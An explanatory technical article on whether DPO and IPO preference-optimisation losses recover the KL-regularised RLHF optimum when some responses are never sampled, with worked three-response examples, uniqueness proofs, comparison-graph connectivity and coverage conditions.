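# Do sampled preference-optimisation losses recover the true optimum when some responses are never sampled?

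## What is the true optimum, and what does a sampled loss measure?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, record which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of response they preferred. This happens late in a model's development, during post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into instruction fine-tuning (the model learns to answer in the right format), preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

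The older method for the preference stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning and minimises a single loss on the comparisons. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, still lists DPO, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a typical part of current training.

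DPO was introduced with the claim that the policy minimising its loss is the one RLHF would reach if it optimised perfectly. Whether this is true depends on which responses the preference comparisons contain.

### The objective and its solution

A prompt is the text a user supplies, and a response, y, is the whole text the model returns. A policy, π, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Real models build a response token by token, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats each complete response as one choice from a finite but enormous set. This simplification doesn't affect the arguments here. They apply to one prompt at a time, so the formulas can omit the prompt.

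The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that preference training starts from, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The standard measure of how far a policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over responses y ∼ π

Here log is the natural logarithm, and y ∼ π means that y is sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The average is over responses sampled from π, not from π_ref.

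Preferences enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response a reward r(y) and gives the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ as

p(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Preferences depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. The model also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

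With these pieces the goal of RLHF takes one line:

J(π) = (average of r(y) over y ∼ π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. In practice, RLHF maximises J with an estimated reward. The "true optimum" is the policy that maximises J with the true reward, meaning the reward that underlies the raters' choices.

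That policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. The KL term is itself an average over responses from π, so both parts of J merge into a single average of

r(y) − β·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β·log( π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerator on the right would be a policy, except that its values add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z makes it one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over every response y.

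Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not contain π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So the target policy π\* is the only maximiser of J, with value β·log Z, and a policy π falls short of this optimum by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π\*). The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a neural network of fixed size may not be able to represent them all. π\* has the same support as π_ref, meaning that it gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce.

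A small example illustrates most of the theory. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards ln 2, 0 and ln 3, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r(y) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Reference policy π_ref(y) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Target policy π\*(y) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

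The third row adds up to Z = 2, so the target policy is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) and J(π\*) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which is an expected reward of about 0.780 minus a KL penalty of about 0.087. The untrained reference policy has a J of about 0.597. A policy that always gives the third response gets the highest possible reward, ln 3, but its KL penalty is also ln 3, so its J is 0. The true optimum therefore assigns a specific probability to each response, and identifying the best response is only part of finding it.

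### From the objective to a loss on comparisons

Nobody can compute π\* for a real language model from the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β·log Z.

Z is still there, but it is the same number for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so on substitution the two copies of β·log Z cancel:

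p(y ≻ y′) = σ( β·log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β·log( π\*(y′) / π_ref(y′) ) ).

Preferences now appear in terms of the target policy and the reference policy alone. The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy π in training and picks π so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. If y_w is the response that the rater preferred and y_l the other one, the DPO loss for that comparison is

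−log σ( β·log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β·log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ).

The implicit reward of y under π is β·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). In the example, the target policy's implicit rewards are 0, −ln 2 and ln(3/2), each of which is ln 2 less than the true reward. This constant difference is log Z, and it cancels when two responses are compared. Responses 1 and 2 differ by ln 2 in both implicit and true reward, so under the model, raters prefer response 1 with probability σ(ln 2) = 2/3.

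This derivation starts from the target policy and shows that π\* reproduces the preference probability of every pair. Training looks for a policy that reproduces the preferences in the data, but that policy is guaranteed to be π\* only if the data meet certain conditions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, when π_ref gives every response positive probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy (up to that harmless constant). But their theorem assumes a known reward for every response, and comparisons supply less than that.

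Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a squared-error alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss for one comparison is

( log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2β) )².

IPO regresses the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed number instead of pushing it ever wider. Its true optimum is also different, because its objective replaces the reward with the probability that y beats a random response from the pool that supplies the comparisons. The solution keeps the same exponential form, with that probability in the exponent, and does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. In the example, if the pool contains all three responses equally, IPO's target is roughly (0.34, 0.29, 0.37). This is much flatter than DPO's target at the same β, because win probabilities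 differ by less than rewards do.

### Three distributions

That pool is the sampling distribution, μ, from which the two compared responses are drawn. The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy the penalty is measured against, and π is the model at the current point in training. Much confusion about DPO comes from conflating μ with the other two. In ordinary offline DPO, μ and π_ref stay fixed while π moves away from both.

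In the basic recipe that Rafailov and colleagues present, μ equals π_ref, because both responses are sampled from the reference policy before people label them and training begins. Song and colleagues note that other work, including that of Azar and colleagues, allows μ to be a different distribution. This describes practice better, including two of the experiments in the original DPO paper. For summarisation, the compared summaries came from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from a large model that they could not identify. They had no matching reference policy, so they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used the result as π_ref. They describe this as a way to mitigate the shift between the true source of the data and the π_ref in the loss, but it cannot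 be expected to make the two equal.

Whether the true optimum depends on μ varies by method. DPO's does not change with μ, because J contains only π and π_ref. IPO's does change, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and μ. The paper shows that for some preferences, changing μ alone can change which response ranks highest. It also warns that DPO's independence from μ is fragile, because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model being right. Even when that model is exactly right, μ still appears in DPO's loss, though not in J.

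### Population loss and sampled loss

There are two versions of that loss. The population loss is an average over the whole sampling distribution with exact preference probabilities. Writing s(y) for the implicit reward, the population loss of DPO is

the average of −p(y ≻ y′)·log σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) over y, y′ ∼ μ.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes this as the regime of unlimited preference data. In practice, a computer minimises the sampled loss, which is an average over a finite list of prompts, response pairs and recorded choices. In the example, the population loss uses the exact probability, 2/3, that response 1 is preferred to response 2. With three votes on that pair, all three favour response 1 with probability 8/27 (about 30%), and the sampled loss then treats the preference as certain.

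For IPO, connecting the population loss to the sampled loss requires a proof, because the population loss involves each response's win rate against all of μ, while a rater compares only two responses at a time. Azar and colleagues show that replacing the win rates with the single recorded choice changes the population loss only by a constant, so the minimiser stays the same. Their proof relies on both responses being drawn independently from the same μ.

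Distinguishing the population loss from the sampled loss separates problems caused by the sampling distribution μ from those caused by chance. Chen and colleagues work with exact preferences for this reason, although real data consist of noisy choices. If the population loss does not single out π\*, more data from the same μ will not help. "Never sampled" also has two meanings. A response is missing from the population loss only if μ gives it probability zero, but it is missing from the sampled loss whenever it is not drawn. For a language model, almost every possible response is missing from the sampled loss. The dialogue data above, for example, contain only two responses per prompt.

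Both versions depend on π only through its probabilities for sampled responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why J and the DPO loss can share an optimal policy, π\*, and still have very different sets of optimal solutions. J, by contrast, is an average over responses from π itself, so any response with nonzero probability under the policy contributes its reward to J and its log-ratio to the penalty, whether or not a rater saw it. As Song and colleagues stress, estimating the KL term therefore requires fresh samples from the current policy. RLHF draws such samples throughout training, which takes considerable compute. DPO does not, which is its main practical attraction but also the reason its loss omits responses that were never sampled.

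Azar and colleagues use a case like the example in an appendix, with three responses, a uniform reference policy, and a sampling distribution that picks the first two responses with probability 1/2 each and never picks the third. Every comparison is therefore between responses 1 and 2, and with unlimited comparisons the 2/3 preference is known exactly. Response 3 has the highest reward, carries half of the target policy's probability and accounts for half of the optimal J, yet π(3) does not appear in the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) states that the DPO objective has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of a high-reward response absent from the comparisons. Does minimising the loss still lead to the target policy, (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), if response 3 is never sampled?

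## When is the target policy the only minimiser of the population loss?

The target policy is the only minimiser of the loss when the comparisons cover every response and the preference probabilities are exact. Azar and colleagues proved this for IPO. DPO has a similar guarantee, but the two methods require different conditions on the data, and a dataset that works for DPO can lead IPO to the wrong policy.

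### The theorem for IPO

Write w(y) for the win rate of y against μ, which takes the place of the reward in IPO's objective. The target policy π\* is then proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β). Let h be the difference between the log-ratios of two responses:

h(y, y′) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_ref(y′) ).

Under the target policy, h(y, y′) equals (w(y) − w(y′))/β for every pair. Azar and colleagues turn this system of equations into one loss by squaring the errors:

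L(π) = the average of ( h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β )² over y, y′ ∼ μ.

L is never negative and L(π\*) = 0, so the target policy π\* is a minimiser. By their Theorem 2, it is the only minimiser, and L has no other local minimum, if the sampling distribution and the reference policy have the same support and the search covers only policies with that support.

Both conditions are necessary. If μ gave a response zero probability, L would contain no term for it, and Azar and colleagues' counterexample with three responses shows that uniqueness then fails. If μ produced a response that π_ref cannot, the log-ratio would divide by zero. The restriction on policies is also necessary, because without it a policy could move some of its probability to responses outside the support while keeping all the ratios inside it the same. The KL penalty in the objective would then be infinite, but L would still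 be zero.

For the proof, give each response in the support a logit θ(y), which can be any real number, and let π(y) be exp(θ(y)) divided by the sum of these terms. The sum cancels in h, which leaves θ(y) − θ(y′) plus a number that depends only on π_ref. L is therefore quadratic in the logits, and its second-order part is

the sum of μ(y)·μ(y′)·( θ(y) − θ(y′) )² over all pairs.

A sum of squares is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Convexity alone allows more than one minimiser, but the sum stays at zero along a direction only if that direction changes θ(y) and θ(y′) by the same amount for every sampled pair. Since μ covers the whole support, this means changing all the logits by the same amount. Such a change multiplies every exp(θ(y)) by a common factor, which the normalisation removes, so the policy stays the same. Therefore only one policy minimises L.

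In the running example (rewards ln 2, 0 and ln 3, uniform π_ref, β = 1) with a uniform μ, the win rates are 0.522, 0.361 and 0.617. Logits of (0.161, 0, 0.256) have the same differences as these win rates, and so do logits of (100.161, 100, 100.256). Both sets of logits give IPO's target policy, roughly (0.34, 0.29, 0.37).

The proof treats every logit as a free parameter. In a neural network, the logits come from shared weights, and the loss need not be convex in those weights.

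### The same argument for DPO

DPO's population loss is easiest to understand one pair at a time. Let p be the true probability that raters prefer y to y′, and let q = σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards s assign to the same event. Counting both orders, the pair contributes

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q),

weighted by how often it occurs. This is the cross-entropy between p and q, and it is smallest when q = p and nowhere else. For responses 1 and 2 in the example, p is 2/3. The cross-entropy is 0.637 at q = 2/3, 0.693 at q = 1/2 and 0.838 at q = 0.9.

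Under Bradley–Terry, the target policy π\* reproduces every preference probability p, so it minimises the cross-entropy of every pair at once. Without this assumption, lowering one pair's cross-entropy could raise another's. Any other minimiser must also match p on every sampled pair, which fixes the difference in implicit reward between the two responses at r(y) − r(y′). If μ has the same support as π_ref and the draws are independent, every pair gets sampled, so every such difference is fixed. The implicit rewards are then known up to a common constant, and since probabilities must add up to 1, that constant is also fixed and the minimiser is π\*.

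Kim and colleagues state the first half of this, that π\* is a global minimiser, as a proposition and do not claim it is new. Chen and colleagues give the counterpart of the convexity step for DPO. If μ has full support and one logit is held fixed, the DPO loss has positive curvature in every direction. The loss is not quadratic, but it also has only one minimum.

### Why recorded votes can replace win rates

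IPO's sampled loss uses recorded votes in place of win rates, and the proof that this is legitimate shows why the pairs must be independent. Let I be 1 if the rater prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues' Proposition 3 compares L with

the average of ( h(y, y′) − I/β )² over y, y′ ∼ μ.

The two are equal up to a constant only after averaging over all pairs. For responses 1 and 2 in the example, the average of I is 2/3, while the difference in win rates is 0.161.

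To see why the averages agree, expand both squares. The term h² appears in both, and the squares of the other terms don't contain π, so only the cross-terms matter. Write a(y) for the log-ratio log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), so that h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). In L, the cross-term is the average of

( a(y) − a(y′) )·( w(y) − w(y′) ).

Expanding this gives products such as a(y)·w(y′). If y and y′ are independent, the average of such a product is the average of a times the average of w. If both come from the same μ, the average of w is 1/2, because two independent draws from μ are equally likely to beat each other. The cross-term then simplifies to the average of (2w(y) − 1)·a(y).

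In the version with votes, the cross-term is the average of a(y)·I − a(y′)·I. For a given y, the vote I averages w(y), because the opponent y′ is drawn from μ independently of y. For a given y′, it averages 1 − w(y′). Substituting these gives the average of (2w(y) − 1)·a(y) again, which proves the proposition. Both halves of the proof fail if y′ depends on y or if the two responses come from different distributions.

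In practice, Azar and colleagues enter each comparison twice, once in each order, to reduce variance. Adding the two squared terms gives IPO's loss for a single comparison, up to constants.

### What happens to IPO when the pairs are not independent

Consider that loss for one pair on which raters disagree. A share p of the votes pulls h(y, y′) towards 1/(2β), and the rest pull it towards −1/(2β). The net pull is towards

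(p − 1/2)/β.

In the running example, this means gaps of 1/6 for response 1 over response 2, 1/10 for 3 over 1, and 1/4 for 3 over 2. No policy can satisfy all three, because 1/6 + 1/10 is slightly more than 1/4. The minimiser is a least-squares fit, with each pair weighted by its frequency. When the pairs are independent draws from a uniform μ, the mismatch of 1/60 spreads evenly over the three pairs, giving gaps of 0.161, 0.094 and 0.256. These are the differences in win rate that define IPO's target. Other pair frequencies lead to different gaps.

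The effect is tiny here because Bradley–Terry probabilities are nearly linear in reward when the rewards are close together. It becomes large when they are not. Take three responses with rewards 6, 3 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, and suppose that raters cast fresh votes on every pair. The IPO minimiser then depends heavily on how the pairs come about:

| How the pairs arise | Best : middle | Best : worst |
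|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws from a uniform μ | 24 : 1 | 563 : 1 |
| Best against worst of three uniform draws | 18 : 1 | 327 : 1 |
| Best or middle from one model, worst from another | 1.6 : 1 | 145 : 1 |
| Only neighbours in quality, equally often | 92 : 1 | 8,530 : 1 |

The numbers are ratios of probabilities under the minimising policy. Only the first row is IPO's target for a uniform μ. The second row is not IPO's target for the distribution of responses in the data either, where the best and worst responses each make up 3/8 and the middle one 1/4. Under that target, the best response would be 401 times as likely as the worst.

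The third row shows a possible problem with pairs from two models. The two better responses are compared only with the worst one, which both beat over 95% of the time, so their scores are almost the same. In a pool of all three responses, comparisons between the two better ones would also contribute to their win rates.

DPO's minimiser is the same in all four rows. Kim and colleagues explicitly allow the two responses in a pair to be dependent. Under Bradley–Terry, π\* minimises the cross-entropy of each pair separately, so how often each pair occurs doesn't matter, provided the pairs link all the responses. DPO still needs votes that reflect raters' preferences. If a pipeline ranks several responses, pairs the best with the worst and reuses the ranking as the label, the labels are unanimous by construction, which causes a separate problem with finite data.

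### IPO's target depends on the sampling distribution

Even with independent pairs, IPO's target changes with μ, the distribution that opponents are drawn from. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that opponents need not come from π_ref, although they usually do. Two developers with the same raters, reference policy and β can therefore have different true optima if they choose different opponents.

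DPO avoids this because its objective, as Azar and colleagues show, has the same form as IPO's but averages the log-odds of y beating a response y′ drawn from μ, instead of the probability. Under Bradley–Terry, those log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and μ affects only the constant. IPO averages σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is nonlinear in the reward, so its target depends on μ. With rewards 6, 3 and 0 and β = 0.1, IPO's target under a uniform μ favours the best response over the worst by 563 to 1. If μ instead puts 80% of its probability on the middle response and 10% on each of the others, the ratio is about 3,800 to 1.

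The order of the responses still stays the same in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that it always does when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. Without it the order can change, which Chen and colleagues prove with an example. Response 1 narrowly beats each of the others, while responses 2, 3 and 4 form a strict hierarchy in which the higher one almost always wins. If μ consists almost entirely of response 4, then responses 2 and 3 have win rates near 1, and response 1, which beats all the others, comes third with a win rate just above 1/2. Chen and colleagues also show that no single μ ranks such a universal winner first for every set of preferences. For each particular set some μ does, but finding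 it requires knowing the preferences that the data were meant to reveal.

When Bradley–Terry fails, DPO's minimiser depends on μ too. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is still the RLHF optimum for the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits the comparisons, as long as a finite best fit exists. But that reward depends on which comparisons the data contain. Chen and colleagues' first-order condition implies that the minimising policy gives every response the correct average win rate against μ, even if its win rates for individual pairs are wrong.

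DPO's minimiser can depend on μ when preferences form a cycle. Suppose that response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 3/4, and let π_ref be uniform and β = 1. With a uniform μ, the minimiser is uniform. With μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), it is about (0.33, 0.25, 0.42). Response 3 gains because it beats response 1, which is now sampled most often.

### From full support to a connected comparison graph

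If the supports are equal and the two responses are drawn independently, the minimiser is unique because every pair gets compared. DPO can have a unique minimiser with far fewer pairs. For one prompt, the comparisons form a graph whose nodes are the responses and whose edges join the pairs that raters compare. Each edge fixes the difference in implicit reward between its two responses, and these differences add up along a path. If a path connects every response to every other, all the differences are fixed.

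Suppose raters in the running example compare response 1 with 2 and response 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. They prefer response 1 to 2 with probability 2/3, so π(1) must be twice π(2). They prefer response 3 to 2 with probability 3/4, so π(3) must be three times π(2). The only policy that satisfies both conditions is the target policy, (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). With K responses, K − 1 well-chosen pairs out of the possible K(K − 1)/2 are enough to determine the target policy.

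Statisticians have known this condition for decades from ranking problems such as sports tournaments. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites as a classical result that the Bradley–Terry model is identifiable, meaning that exact preference probabilities determine its rewards, if and only if the comparison graph is connected. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that a constraint must also fix the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward, for instance by requiring the rewards to sum to zero. For a policy, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes this constant. The survey also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two items. In that model a comparison links several responses at once, and connectedness is again the condition.

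If we replace μ(y)·μ(y′) in the sum of squares from Azar and colleagues' proof with the frequency of each pair, the matrix behind the sum is the graph's Laplacian. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that on a connected graph this matrix has exactly one zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector has equal entries. Moving along this eigenvector changes all logits by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. A graph in several pieces has one independent flat direction per piece, and all but one of them alter the policy.

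The minimiser may not be unique even when every response appears in the data. Suppose there are two short responses and two long ones, and raters only compare short with short and long with long. The loss fixes the ratio of probabilities within each group but not how probability is divided between the groups, so a policy that almost never gives a long response can have the same loss as the target. This can happen when a dataset pairs similar responses, but not when the responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ.

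For IPO, a connected graph gives a unique minimiser, but that minimiser may not be IPO's target. In the table above, the graph linking neighbours in quality is connected, and the loss's only minimiser is the policy with odds of 8,530 to 1. IPO needs independent pairs for the minimiser to be its target.

A comparison graph is also either connected or not, but with a finite number of votes, the error depends on how efficiently information spreads through it, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) puts it. A long chain of comparisons spreads information inefficiently.

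### Matching the target on subsets of responses

*COPR* (2024), a method for training one model on a succession of preference datasets, comes with a uniqueness result of its own. Instead of a difference between two responses, it works with a policy's relative probabilities within a subset Y of responses:

P(y | Y) = π(y) / (the sum of π(y′) over y′ in Y).

A policy equals the target on all responses if and only if its relative probabilities match the target's on every proper subset of two or more responses (Proposition 1). The paper summarises this as learning the optimal policy under "sufficient sampling".

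The proof needs only two subsets. Let y₁ be any response. Agreement on the subset of everything except y₁ means π = γ₁·π\* there, for some constant γ₁. Agreement on the pair {y₁, y₂} means π = γ₂·π\* for those two responses. Since y₂ belongs to both subsets, γ₁ = γ₂, and since both policies sum to 1, this common factor is 1. The policies therefore agree about y₁.

"Sufficient sampling" is a strong assumption. One of the two subsets contains every possible response but one, which for a language model is an enormous set. The last step also assumes that the trained policy gives no probability to responses outside the list, the same restriction as in Azar and colleagues' theorem. The proposition also needs at least three responses. With only two, no subset fits the proposition's description, so every policy satisfies the condition trivially, including wrong ones.

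The graph argument reaches the same conclusion from a much weaker assumption. It requires only subsets that overlap in a chain and together cover all the responses, and these subsets can be as small as pairs. Any argument of this kind still requires every response to be covered. *COPR* acknowledges that sampling is generally insufficient in practice, and the factor γ then no longer has to equal 1.

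The proposition also assumes that the relative probabilities to be matched come from the true target, whereas *COPR* builds them from a hand-made reward based on rank. Among J ranked responses, the one in position j from the bottom gets a score of (2j − J − 1)/J. In the running example, the scores are 0, −2/3 and 2/3, which lead to a policy of about (0.29, 0.15, 0.56) instead of (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). The scores also depend on which responses were ranked together. In a ranking of two, the winner always scores 1 more than the loser. If raters ranked all three pairs separately, response 3 would have to lead both response 1 and response 2 by 1, and response 1 would have to lead response 2 by 1. No policy can match all three, because response 3 would lead response 2 by 2 if the other two leads were both 1.

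### The conditions

Both methods need the following for the target policy to be the only minimiser of the population loss:

- The compared responses are exactly those in the support of π_ref, and each prompt's comparison graph is connected. Independent draws from a μ with the same support as π_ref guarantee this.
- The search covers only policies with that support.
- The target policy is realisable, meaning that the model can represent it exactly.
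- The preference probabilities are exact and reflect only what raters think of the two responses, not the rule that selected the pair.

DPO also needs preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, but the two responses in a pair don't have to be independent.

IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, but both responses must be drawn independently from the same distribution μ. The policy it finds is then the optimum for that μ, and a different μ would generally give a different policy.

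## What happens when some responses are never sampled?

If no comparison includes response 3, minimising the loss no longer leads to the target policy, because many other policies reach the same minimum. DPO's population loss is at its minimum whenever π(1) is twice π(2), which leaves every policy of the form

(2m/3, m/3, 1 − m), with 0 < m ≤ 1,

where m is the total probability of the two sampled responses. The target policy is one of these, with m = 1/2. Here are four of them, with the value of J for the original reward of response 3 and for a much lower one:

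| Policy | m | J if r(3) = ln 3 | J if r(3) = −ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.645, 0.323, 0.032) | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.69 | −1.01 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) | 0.03 | 0.13 | −3.16 |

All four policies have the same loss, but with the original rewards, only the target policy in the third row does better than the untrained reference policy, whose J is 0.597. A policy can therefore minimise the loss exactly and still do worse than the reference policy.

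The last column changes the reward of response 3 from ln 3 to −ln 10, which makes it the worst response instead of the best. The target policy is now the one in the second row, and the old target policy has a J of about −1. But the comparisons are the same as before, because none of them involves response 3. A method that relies only on these comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, however many comparisons it has. A method that gets the probability of response 3 right must be using information from somewhere else.

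### The full set of minimisers

For IPO, Azar and colleagues derive the minimisers of the loss when μ picks responses 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. The comparisons fix the ratio π(1)/π(2) at exp((w(1) − w(2))/β), which is exp(1/6) ≈ 1.18 in the running example, and every policy with this ratio is a global minimiser. IPO's objective still has a single optimum, because response 3 has a definite win rate of 0.675 against μ. But that win rate can't be measured from the comparisons, because none of them include response 3.

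Kim and colleagues (Lemma 1) show how to turn any minimiser of the DPO loss into another. We multiply the probabilities of all the sampled responses by the same positive number φ, chosen so that they add up to less than 1, then distribute the remaining probability over the unsampled responses in any way. Starting from the target policy, φ = 0.06 gives (0.02, 0.01, 0.97). The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) corresponds to φ = 2, which the lemma excludes because no probability remains for response 3, but its loss is the same.

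Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, arrive at the same set by asking when DPO converges to π\* with unlimited data. Since a minimiser must match the true preference probability of every sampled pair, each of these pairs satisfies

π(y)/π(y′) = π\*(y)/π\*(y′).

Applying this to every sampled pair gives π = C·π\* on the sampled responses, for some constant C. Let Ω be the set of responses that π\* can produce but μ can't. The loss has no term for these responses, so the policy on Ω is arbitrary. Xiong and colleagues conclude that DPO is guaranteed to reach π\* only if Ω is empty. They also express this as a requirement that the coverage coefficient of π\*, the largest value of π\*(y)/μ(y), be finite. In the running example it is infinite, because π\* gives probability 1/2 to a response that μ never samples.

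For these minimisers, the shortfall in J, β·KL(π ‖ π\*), has a simple form. If π = C·π\* on the sampled responses, the divergence is

m·log( m/m\* ) + (1 − m)·log( (1 − m)/(1 − m\*) ) + (1 − m)·KL(π_U ‖ π\*_U).

Here m and m\* are the total probabilities that π and π\* give to the sampled responses, while π_U and π\*_U are the two policies restricted to the unsampled responses and rescaled to sum to 1. The first two terms are the shortfall from giving the sampled responses too much or too little total probability. The last term is the shortfall from dividing the remaining probability wrongly among the unsampled responses, and it is zero in the example because there is only one unsampled response. The ratios among sampled responses add nothing to the shortfall because the data already determine them correctly.

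Each unsampled response is an isolated node in the comparison graph, so it adds one flat direction to the loss. If there are K possible responses and the comparisons link S of them, the minimisers form a set with K − S dimensions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so S is negligible and the set has about 10^470 dimensions.

### Responses outside the reference policy's support

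In the running example, μ gives response 3 zero probability, but the reference policy can still produce it. The consequences differ when the reference policy also gives some responses zero probability.

If π_ref can produce a response that μ can't, the loss doesn't determine what probability the policy gives that response, as with response 3. J stays finite whatever that probability is, although J can be very low.

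Kim and colleagues conclude that every minimiser gives zero probability to any response that μ can produce but π_ref can't. The target policy does the same, so this isn't an error relative to J. But in theory, adding a human expert's excellent answer to the comparisons doesn't help if the reference policy can't produce it.

If neither the sampling distribution μ nor the reference policy π_ref can produce a response, the loss again does not determine its probability, but J is minus infinity if the policy gives it any probability. Song and colleagues build their general results on this case. They set μ = π_ref, as in the basic DPO recipe, so a response that is never sampled also has zero probability under the reference policy.

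### Two coverage conditions

Song and colleagues compare how much coverage DPO and reinforcement learning need. They use two conditions, counting 0/0 as 0:

- Global coverage: there is a finite number C_glo such that π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C_glo for every policy π and every response y.
- Local KL-ball coverage: for every policy within a given distance of the reference policy, KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε_KL, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is at most some number C_KL, which depends on ε_KL.

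A policy may put all its probability on one response, so if the first condition applies to every policy, C_glo is at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. This lower bound is 3 for a uniform reference policy over three responses, and infinite if π_ref can't produce one of the responses.

The local condition avoids this problem because a policy that uses a response with zero probability under the reference policy has an infinite KL divergence, so it is outside the ball. C_KL is never larger than C_glo, and Song and colleagues remark that it is always finite. But it can be very large, because the KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the policy's own probability. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in 500,000 samples, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. The ratio for that response is 50,000,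 but the KL divergence is only about 0.99. In general, the ratio can grow exponentially with ε_KL, so Song and colleagues must assume that C_KL is reasonably small for their guarantee to be useful.

### What can go wrong without global coverage

Song and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that if global coverage fails, some policy fits the data as well as possible but has J = −∞.

The proof uses three responses, of which π_ref can produce only the first two. It assumes that DPO has done better than its loss can guarantee. The loss determines implicit rewards only up to a constant, but the proof assumes that they match the true rewards themselves, with a mean squared error of at most ε over samples from π_ref. To simplify the formulas, add a constant to all the rewards so that Z = 1. The target policy is then

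π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) for responses 1 and 2, and π\*(3) = 0.

Now consider a policy whose implicit rewards for responses 1 and 2 are both too low by √ε. Its mean squared error is exactly ε, so it satisfies the assumption. Its probabilities for the two responses are

π(y) = π\*(y)·exp(−√ε/β),

which add up to exp(−√ε/β), slightly less than 1. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and only response 3 is left. So π(3) is positive while π_ref(3) is zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and J is minus infinity.

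With β = 1, if each implicit reward is 0.01 too low, about 1% of the probability ends up on response 3. For example, a target policy of (2/3, 1/3, 0) becomes about (0.660, 0.330, 0.010). A smaller error puts less probability on response 3, but J is still minus infinity. Without the extra assumption about the constant, even a perfect fit could still put probability on response 3, because every value of m gives the same loss.

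Song and colleagues designed the example to answer an objection to earlier counterexamples, which allowed arbitrarily large errors in DPO's implicit rewards and assumed that raters always agree. Under Bradley–Terry, such agreement requires infinite rewards. The new example has bounded rewards, noisy preferences and only tiny errors in the implicit rewards.

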